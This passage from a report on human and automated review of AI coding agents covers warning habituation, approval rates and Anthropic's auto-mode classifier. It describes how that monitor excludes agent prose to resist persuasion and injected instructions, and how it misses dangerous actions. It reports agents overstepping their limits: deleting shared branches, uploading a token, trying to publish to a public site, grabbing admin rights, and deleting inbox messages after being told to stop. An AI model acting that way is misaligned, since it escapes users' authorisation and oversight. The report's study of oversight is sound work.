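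They then repeated the training for one of the three settings, the story questions with the general reward model. This time they used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy barely improved. They also found that the code for the programming task had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not repeat that training.

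Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, since human judges often lack the full context too. The published paper does not mention this. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges, and no one else appears to have published a replication of it. The judges' errors are still good evidence that people approve wrong answers when the argument is persuasive, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such arguments. The critics nonetheless think the risk is plausible, especially for future models.

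The faulty set-up still resembles one way a developer might train an agent to write risk analyses. An agent that has not opened the audio folder is like the model that never saw the end of the story, and a reviewer who approves from the text alone is like the reward model. If a developer trained the agent on such approvals, it would learn which sentences make people click "Allow". In the repeated experiment, giving the full story to both the writer and the judge solved the problem. For risk analyses, that would mean having the agent list the files before writing, and collecting ratings from people who had opened the folder.

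## Empty reasons and routine consent dialogs

A risk analysis can be true but useless. "This may cause data loss" is true of almost any command that changes files, and an agent could write it before every one. Agents may well produce a lot of this boilerplate, because a model learns stock phrases more easily than it learns to judge risk. The closest evidence on how reviewers would respond comes from studies of empty reasons, routine dialogs and repeated warnings.

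### A request with an empty reason

For *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a university in New York and asked to go first. Forty heard only the request, "May I use the xerox machine?" Another 40 also heard "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. The remaining 40 heard the request with a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The researchers counted the favour as small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and as large if they had more.

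| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour | Agreed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) | 37.5% |
| Empty | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) | 50% |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) | 62.5% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason, and consider the reason itself only when agreeing takes some effort.

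The evidence for this is thin. The effect of the empty reason rests on a difference of five people, 14 out of 15 compared with 9 out of 15. If the empty reason made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Langer and colleagues did report a statistically significant result for small favours, but they compared the people who heard no reason with everyone who heard a reason, empty or real. One of the two people making the requests also knew what the researchers expected to find.

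In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculated that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points for small and large favours combined, with a standard error of 11. He added that popular accounts usually leave out the results for large favours and claim that any reason will do.

A partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), did not find the effect. In one of its photocopier studies, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they must have paid attention to the reason. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to reproduce the original result, though Folkes had changed some of the wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This claim is much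 weaker than the popular one and hard to test unless someone can predict when people will be mindful.

An approval prompt resembles both the small favour and the large one. Clicking "Allow" takes almost no effort, but the possible loss is much greater than a few minutes' wait. People at the photocopier also heard immediately how many pages the other person had, whereas the damage from a wrong deletion may not appear for weeks. Reviewers will tend to accept empty reasons if effort makes people consider a reason, but will be more careful if the possible loss matters more. The experiment varied only the effort, so it can't show which is true.

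### Explanations with no information in them

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a phone app to plan a diet for their mother. The researchers told them she wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and would prefer another meal if it made little difference. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two other meals.

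Ten participants saw no explanations. Another ten saw empty ones, such as a request to enter the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The last ten saw real explanations of how the app used these details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and how certain each recommendation was.

| Participants, out of 10, who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
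|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people felt they understood the algorithm after reading empty explanations than after reading real ones. The four who chose the salad after reading empty explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes. They set aside something they knew that counted against the recommendation, as a user might set aside a memory of saving recordings in the audio folder.

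With groups of ten, these results are only suggestive. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 0 against 4 about 9% of the time. The empty explanations also had some content. One told participants that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but the promise alone may have persuaded people. An agent's "The risk of this action is low" likewise gives a verdict without support, so the experiment's explanations may resemble that kind of boilerplate more than they resemble a sentence with no content.

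Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with both empty explanations and no explanation. Otherwise they cannot tell whether people are responding to an explanation's content or only to its presence.

### Consent dialogs that look like licence agreements

Langer and colleagues suspected that people respond to the familiar form of a message as well as to its reasons. They posted a pointless five-question survey to 40 doctors and 40 people picked at random from the telephone directory. Some covering letters took a form the researchers considered normal, either a signed request or an unsigned demand. Others mixed the two, such as a demand with a polite signature. Among the doctors, 11 of 20 who were sent a normal letter returned the survey, compared with 6 of 19 who were sent a mixed one. The other group showed the opposite pattern (4 of 20 and 7 of 19). The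 researchers explained this afterwards by saying that these people were used to different kinds of letter.

In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested the effect of a familiar form on a far larger scale, showing a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The dialog had 12 versions in a 2 × 2 × 3 design. Among other things, they differed in how politely they made the request and whether the button text made it clear that the decision was voluntary.

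Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent, although research in social psychology had suggested that politeness would increase consent. Users accepted a dialog more readily the more it resembled an end-user licence agreement, the long legal text that people must accept before installing a program. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of such agreements had probably taught people to accept this kind of dialog just to get past it. A polite or openly voluntary dialog looks less like a licence agreement, so fewer people accept it automatically. The data suggested that politeness itself slightly increased consent, but the effect of habit was stronger.

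To distinguish habit from thought, the researchers recorded how long users took to respond and whether they opened the online help. These are reasonable signs, but someone who made up their mind long ago can also answer quickly. The researchers could not see how many licence agreements each person had accepted before, so they could only infer that past habit explained the result. The effect on consent itself has much firmer support than the photocopier result. If they divided the users evenly, each version had about 6,700 people, and chance would typically move its acceptance rate by less than one percentage point, whereas it could easily move the rate by 13 points in a group of 15.

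Later studies of cookie banners, the messages on websites that ask for permission to track visitors, suggest other ways design affects consent. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, showed 150 students in two countries a consent dialog, with or without a highlighted button that selected everything. Those who saw the button agreed to more uses of their data, were worse at remembering what they had agreed to, and regretted their choice more often when reminded of it. Machuletz and Böhme also cite an experiment with Facebook's login dialog in which making the text longer or shorter had no effect, apparently because people were used to ignoring it. An agent's risk analysis, however well written, might have no effect for the same reason.

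People don't always accept dialogs out of habit. In a field experiment reported in *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), users accepted all cookies more than half of the time even when the banner had no design tricks, and some of them may not have minded the cookies. But putting some of the options behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards the options that were easier to reach. Many approval prompts let people choose "Allow" with one click but require several clicks to see the contents of the folder.

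### Attention to repeated warnings

Habituation is a declining response to a repeated stimulus. It can affect even rested, conscientious people, whereas approval fatigue comes from the number of decisions. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) describes how users who frequently see security dialogs tend to ignore them.

Most researchers had measured habituation to security warnings at one point in time. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* instead followed people over time, using brain imaging, eye tracking and field experiments. *Polymorphic Warnings On My Mind*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, summarises the result as "The more we see it, the more we ignore it."

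*Your Attention Please* reports an experiment on something close to boilerplate in an approval prompt. Participants answered a series of dialogs in which one field never contained anything useful. Once they were used to ignoring it, the researchers put critical information there. Some versions of the dialog temporarily blocked the risky option and drew attention to the field. Participants who saw these versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw the ordinary dialog. The researchers had also tested such features on what looked like an ordinary request to install a browser plug-in, and the features made people less likely to ignore signs that the software might be harmful.

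Designers can therefore recover some of the lost attention, though this makes every decision slower. But the features worked because the field eventually contained something worth reading. Making reviewers wait for a sentence that never changes would only irritate them, and they might get used to the delay too.

In *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011), Böhme and Grossklags treat attention as a limited resource that all dialogs share. Each false alarm or unnecessary question uses up some of it, leaving less for the next dialog. The developer who adds the question isn't harmed by this and so has little reason to leave it out. They conclude that software should leave only the most important decisions to users. A developer who tells an agent to attach a warning to every action has the same incentive, because each warning seems to have no downside and offers some protection against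 blame.

### General warnings about language models

A general warning can still influence people when they read it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 American adults, using warnings about getting health information from language models. The control group of 116 people saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first went through a set of cards, each with one risk, a short explanation, and an example conversation in which the model answered inappropriately. They had to wait five seconds on each card, then rate how important the risk was and say whether they had known about it. The cards covered either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models' workings produce those risks.

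Everyone then viewed the same five conversations, on topics such as diabetes and loneliness, and answered questions about trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in the models was 3.13 in the control group and 2.73 among people who had seen the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than cards about general risks. The explanation of how the models work had no clear additional effect.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model. Average confidence was 3.97 in the control group and 3.85 among people who saw the cards, a difference that chance could explain. In exploratory tests, the cards seemed to raise confidence among people who knew more about AI and lower it among those who least enjoyed analytical thinking. Many participants wrote that people should be cautious and verify important information, but few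 said what they would verify or how.

Confidence is an awkward measure here, because people who learn that a tool is riskier than they thought might reasonably become less sure when to use it. The researchers measured it with a single question and did not test whether people's decisions improved. Participants also saw the cards only once and had to spend time on them, while a reviewer who sees risk text on every approval prompt will probably give it much less attention. A routine warning would therefore probably reduce trust less than the cards did, and even the cards produced no clear gain in knowing when to rely on the model.

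### "This may cause data loss" before every action

None of these experiments tested whether people would approve an AI agent's action. Participants gave up a few minutes at a photocopier, chose a meal for an imaginary person, or clicked through a short dialog with little to lose. Reviewers whose irreplaceable files are at risk may read more carefully, as participants did when asked for a large favour. But some developers already approve agents' requests by habit.

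A reviewer who takes a general warning seriously will probably become more cautious about every action. Suppose that reviewers approve 55% of harmful actions and 92% of harmless ones without the warning, which is about what Hossain and colleagues measured. Suppose also that the warning lowers both rates by 10 percentage points. Among 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, the reviewers would then stop two more harmful actions and refuse 98 more harmless ones, without getting any better at telling the two kinds apart. Both approval rates would probably rise again gradually as reviewers got used to the warning.

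A warning on every action also doesn't help the reviewer tell which actions are harmful. In the earlier count of 1,000 actions, 2% were harmful, compared with about 7.5% of those flagged (4 of 53). If the agent had flagged all 1,000, 2% of the flagged actions would have been harmful. The reviewer could not learn from experience that the warnings were useless either, because "may cause data loss" remains true whether or not any data is lost.

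Routine warnings may do the most harm when the agent has a real risk to report. If it lists the audio folder and writes "This folder contains 14 recordings with no other copy", the sentence will appear where the reviewer expects boilerplate, and someone who has skipped that line 200 times will probably skip it again.

One remedy is for the agent to warn only when it has found a specific danger, but reviewers might then treat a prompt without a warning as safe, much as people in the flight simulator missed events that the aid did not announce.

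A line that appears on every prompt but changes with the action might avoid both problems. For a deletion, the agent's software could display how many files the command would remove, the date of the newest, and whether a backup exists. For the audio folder, a date from the previous evening would look odd for a disposable cache, and the reviewer could notice this without relying on the agent's interpretation. Reviewers might still stop reading the line after a few hundred prompts, but unlike a standard warning, it would give them a reason to look.

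## Coding agents: how often developers stop a dangerous command

Many programmers already see a line of text above each command they approve, but it describes the command, not its risk. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In Manual mode, it runs read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without asking, but it asks for approval before most commands that could change something.

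### The line above the command

Anthropic's documentation shows an example approval prompt for a command that runs a project's tests. The prompt has the title "Bash command" (Bash is the program that carries out typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes; yes, and stop asking about commands that begin this way; yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions; or no.

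Three of these four answers approve the command, and two of those three also reduce the number of later prompts. Refusing takes slightly more work, because choosing "No" alone usually stops the agent. A user who wants the agent to try something else has to type a comment with the refusal.

The agent almost certainly writes the description itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* groups "tool-call descriptions" with the agent's other prose and separates both from the command that runs. "Run the test suite" includes no judgment about risk, so it is less reassuring than the three sentences about the audio folder. A description can still mislead if the agent has misunderstood what the command will affect.

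Until version 2.1.257, Claude Code users could press Ctrl+E at a prompt to read a longer, model-written explanation of the command, according to Anthropic's guide to keyboard shortcuts. The guide does not mention risks. Anthropic (2026) removed the feature on 1 September and gave no reason in its release notes. Six days earlier, it had added a tip about auto mode to Bash prompts, along with the one-key option to switch to it.

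Reviewers who suspect nothing have no reason to press the key that shows an explanation, so the explanation cannot warn them. Those who press it have already hesitated and may read the explanation more critically than most, but any false reassurance in it would reach the reviewers who were closest to refusing the command.

### A request for an "Explain" button

Some users want more explanation of the commands they are asked to approve. In *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a thread on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a user asked for an “Explain” button beside the existing choices. The agent often proposed chains of commands, or tools the user rarely used, so the user had to look up each part elsewhere and guess whether the whole chain matched what they had intended.

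The button would list the programs in the chain, the meaning of each option and path, the order of the steps, the agent's purpose, and the expected result with common ways it could fail. The first three depend only on the command, so a reader could check them against the manual. The last two depend on the agent's assumptions about the project, and if those were wrong, the explanation would be too. The user also suggested highlighting risky patterns such as recursive deletion, which software could do without the agent's help.

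The user wanted the button for safety, for trust and to learn unfamiliar tools, and said they would use the agent for more terminal work if they understood its commands. More use is a benefit only if the explanations are right or the user notices when they are wrong.

A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, confirmed that the approval card showed why the agent had paused but not what the command did. The writer suggested pasting the command into a separate chat. That is slower, but the second chat starts without the agent's history, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake from earlier in the task. For the disk-space command, though, the name "cache" could still lead it to treat the contents as unimportant.

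### Approval in ordinary use

Users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's article on auto mode, and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The refusal rate therefore fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have become better at proposing what they want. The users who still see prompts may also differ from those who saw them earlier. Rules that let trusted commands through are an unlikely cause, since the remaining prompts should be for riskier commands, which would lower the approval rate.

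An approval rate alone cannot show whether users read the requests. If 97 of every 100 requests were harmless and wanted, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97%, and so would someone who refused three at random. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably routine, but argues that a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which shows they are clearly willing to turn the agent down. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they notice dangers in plans.

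Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some Bash commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules let the agent run any script in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a script can delete files too. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. A risk analysis in the approval prompt could not help these users with the commands they had exempted.

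Developers who do see permission prompts report reading them with varying care. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them. Some look for specific details, with 31.8% checking which file the request names and 25.2% focusing on the command or the title. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

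In the same survey, 63.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at a request they did not expect, and 67.3% were less willing to grant one that did not fit the task. An agent's description can make both surprise and poor fit harder to notice, because it presents the command as a sensible step in the task. However, 62.6% of the full sample of 115 had doubts about whether agents do what they claim. Salerno and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, Reddit and social media, so the respondents may be more interested in the subject than most developers.

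### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested reviewers before it made auto mode the default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything harmful. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, the model that decides in auto mode whether to block an action.

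The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

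The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and adding a tester would have stopped only six of them. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their judgement had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder for both people and the model to recognise as dangerous, so adding a human check helped less than would be expected from the testers' success rate alone.

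Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits the decline in attention to repeated warnings, but fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved most of the dangerous commands, since they approved about five in six even early in a session. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop either. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, and people who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start.

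The result is also hard to reconcile with what developers say about themselves. In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read every prompt carefully. If the same share of testers had done so, and only they had ever refused a command, they would still have stopped just 28% of the dangerous commands they saw. The testers and the survey respondents were different people, though, and Anthropic doesn't report how much programming experience the testers had. Someone who cannot interpret a command may read it carefully and still approve it.

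There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to people at work. Anthropic published it in an announcement promoting the classifier. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they stood to lose almost nothing from a wrong approval. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, the testers had little reason to check. Of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and the testers were working in one. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

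Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, or how many the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. If the testers refused about 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they refused dangerous commands only about 11 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The gap was about 37 points among the volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues, but half of the requests they saw were harmful, which gave them a reason to check carefully.

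Most importantly, the test did not vary the text shown with the command. Anthropic has not published the dangerous commands or their descriptions. If "Run the test suite" had stayed above a command that deleted a database, the test would have measured something close to false reassurance. If the text had accurately described the deletion, 13.6% would be a much worse result for the reviewers.

The test does give a rough starting point for the earlier arithmetic on risk text, which assumed that reviewers approve 55% of harmful actions when they see no risk text. If the figure is really about 86%, false reassurance can raise it by at most 14 points. If an accurate warning lowered approvals to 50%, risk text would then help overall as long as the agent named the danger in more than about 27% of harmful actions, even if reviewers approved every harmful action it falsely called safe. But reviewers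 who approve 86% of dangerous commands may not read warnings either, and the benefit depends heavily on whether they do. If an accurate warning lowered approvals only to 80%, the agent would have to name the danger in 68% of harmful actions.

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These were real projects, which removes one objection to the test. But users chose their own mode, and the figures cover only flagged sessions. Some harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that users were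 never asked to approve, because broad rules can let commands run without a prompt in that mode, while auto mode sets such rules aside.

### A classifier that does not read the agent's reasons

According to the engineering article, the classifier that Anthropic designed to replace the human reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands and other actions, but not the agent's prose or the descriptions attached to its actions. Anthropic's engineers removed that text so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. Their examples of persuasive text include claims that the user "implicitly approved" the action earlier and that the target "is definitely agent-owned". Either claim could appear in an honest agent's risk analysis.

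The engineers also removed the results of the agent's earlier actions, mainly to keep out instructions that an attacker might have planted in a file or web page. When they added the agent's messages and the results, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. They think a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence on the decision. Showing the classifier only the actions, without the user's messages, caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

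This is the nearest published comparison between a reviewer who reads an agent's reasons and one who doesn't, although the reviewer is a model. It has two weaknesses as evidence about risk text. The engineers added the agent's messages and the results at the same time, so they can't say which made the reviewer perform worse. They also measured misses on only 52 real actions, taken from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

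The classifier doesn't see the agent's text, so if the user never mentioned "job abc123", it cannot determine whether the agent found that name by searching or made it up. A person does see the agent's description, directly above the command. The difference is arguably justified, since many people cannot read the command and the classifier can.

In the disk-space example, the classifier would receive the request to free some space and the command `rm -rf ~/Audio/cache`, but no information about the folder's contents. Its instructions treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not count as permission to delete a batch of them. The classifier would therefore probably make the right decision and block the deletion, because the user had never named the folder. It would not need to determine whether the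 files were temporary.

The classifier works in two steps. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err towards blocking. The second reasons in writing about anything the first flagged. Because the second step can only release actions, it can let dangerous ones through but can't catch any that the first step missed. Adding it cut the classifier's wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but raised its misses from 6.6% to 17% of 52 dangerous ones. With so few dangerous actions, the true miss rate after both steps could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

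In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but also found something that looked like consent. For instance, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Human reviewers should have their greatest advantage in such cases, because the person who gave the instruction would know whether they had meant that. The paid testers had little opportunity to use this advantage because the projects weren't theirs.

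If 20 of 1,000 actions were harmful, the classifier, at its measured rates, would block about 17 of them, along with four harmless actions. Reviewers who refused 13.6% of harmful actions and 3% of harmless ones would stop about three harmful actions and refuse 29 harmless ones. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different groups and settings, but it suggests that human attention would be better spent on only the actions the classifier blocks. About four in five of those would be harmful, so reviewers would have good reason to read each prompt.

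When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to ordinary approval prompts. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on individual and team plans started in auto mode, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. The advice depends on careful reviewers, as Anthropic's engineers acknowledged when they wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

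Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts that do not come from the agent's account. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project runs, the classifier now receives the project's current status, which shows what the command would erase. Human reviewers could use the same information in the approval prompt.

### Refusing unrequested actions

Clear descriptions don't guarantee refusals either. In Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as reading recent bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts named the data, recipient or amount in plain language.

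One group of 34 decided on every action. They approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the unrequested ones (96 of 238 decisions). Of the 34, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Without that item, they approved 32% of the unrequested actions. These approvals are therefore less serious mistakes than approving a command that destroys a database, and no real money or messages were involved.

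For a second group of 44 participants, a model let eight actions run automatically and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, for them to approve or reject. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the first group, but approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions. Seeing fewer harmless prompts did not make them stricter, at least in a session of a few minutes.

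The 35 participants in the third group first wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. For each kind, they could always allow the action, never allow it, or have the assistant ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the unrequested actions then came up, they approved 133 of 199 (66.8%).

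Yan does not attribute the gap between the 40.3% and 66.8% approval rates to writing rules. Participants in the third group saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", so the count left out those who objected most strongly and had chosen "never". This probably explains only part of the gap, because the approval rate would still have been 58% if participants had seen and refused all 31 actions that their "never" rules blocked. The groups also differed in how many prompts they saw and what they did beforehand, and Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. But among the participants assigned at random, the share of unrequested activity blocked was still 25 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group that was asked to approve each action.

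People who have written their own rules may feel they have already dealt with the danger and so treat approval prompts as a formality. Their false reassurance would then come from a safeguard rather than from an agent's risk assessment. Yan's data cannot confirm this, and the groups reported feeling similar levels of control, which is slight evidence against it.

The approval rates in three experiments vary widely, partly because the requests were so different:

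| Experiment | Harmful or unrequested actions per person | Share of these approved | Share of harmless or required actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 40.3% | 94.1% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | 1 per session | 86.4% | not reported |

Reviewers did worst where dangerous requests were rarest, as expected from the flight-simulator research on reliable aids. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to rarity, because Anthropic's testers also judged technical commands and worked through longer sessions. In real work, harmful requests are rare, as in the last row, but reviewers often understand what they have asked for, as in the first two.

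### Accidents and near misses

Experiments leave out why the agent proposed the dangerous action, even though the reason determines what its risk assessment would contain. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour includes separate cases in which an agent deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the agent understood the user's goal but took a step the user had not authorised.

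In an example adapted from the log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. "This cancels your job" would have been a natural description, but it might have been false, because the job could have belonged to somebody else. It would have been more useful for a reviewer to know that the agent had matched the job by name and had not checked its owner.

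Anthropic describes three actions that a classifier stopped inside the company. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing records and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

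A reviewer could have caught the third example by comparing the request with the proposed role, without any analysis from the agent. The other two depended more on context. A prompt would leave out what made the action dangerous if it named the public site but not what kind of report it was, or the processes but not the work running on them. Anthropic chose these examples to show the classifier at its best, so they can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch such actions. Neither can the 290 public reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected.

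Some accidents happen because the agent never asks for approval. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text that the model might not follow. In Claude Code, the surrounding software enforces permission rules, so the model cannot skip a prompt that those rules require.

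An agent may do something other than what a reviewer meant to approve, even if the reviewer read the request. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action expecting one thing, but the agent did another. The same developer described an agent that asked to delete the computer's whole C drive, although it was working in a confined environment. When an agent asks to delete something, this developer asks why and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand, with backups in case the reason turns out to be wrong.

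## Reading an agent's plan and activity log

Besides asking permission for single actions, many agents give the user a plan of the steps they intend to take or an activity log of the steps they have taken. A plan lets the user object before the agent carries it out, and Claude Code's users object to 39% of plans. Researchers have tested whether people object to the right plans by asking them to supervise agents that make mistakes.

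These studies bear only indirectly on risk analyses, because plans and logs describe what an agent intends or has done, while a risk analysis describes what could go wrong. The studies are still relevant because the agent that makes the mistakes usually also writes the plan and log, and the reader has to decide how far to rely on them.

### Trust in correct and flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks to complete with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now an old model. It wrote a numbered plan for each task and then turned each main step into one action.

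About half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent started, by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Independently of this, about half supervised the agent while it worked. For each proposed action, they could click "Proceed", write feedback so that the agent tried again, or choose a different action and fill in the details themselves. One group could both edit the plan and supervise the agent, and another could do neither.

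The researchers chose three tasks with correct plans and three with flawed ones, and asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The table covers the 127 participants who could not edit the plans. The last column gives the agent's success rate when nobody intervened.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
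| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 95% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted 87% of the correct plans and 87% of the flawed ones. Trusting the credit card plan was not much of a mistake, because the agent usually succeeded despite the flaw. But the currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent took only one action per step, so it always left a transaction out. The tutorial had covered the one-action limit, so a careful reader could have found the problem in the plan itself.

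He and colleagues suggest that the plans persuaded people because they were clear, logically ordered and covered most of the request. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because nobody worked with a badly written plan or without a plan.

All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so higher risk alone did not lead participants to find the flaws. Participants who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less (correlation −0.29). An agent's statement that the risk is low might therefore raise trust in its plan, although a correlation cannot establish that.

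### Editing plans and approving steps

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who supervised the agent's work corrected or replaced at least one action. Their changes often missed the problem or created a new one. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from 0% to between 10% and 13%. On the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, editing lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% when the agent then worked unsupervised. Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time with no human involvement and 56% of the time when people could both edit the plan and supervise the work, a difference that chance could explain.

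Supervising each action, which resembles answering approval prompts, helped most on the trip to Japan. The plan for that task was correct, so a person who judged the task by its plan would have found nothing wrong. But when the agent had to choose between suggested itineraries, it usually picked one that did not match the request. Participants who approved each action could see the chosen itinerary, and the success rate rose from 6% to 23% among those who had not edited the plan. Most of the trips still failed, partly because some participants did not notice the mismatch.

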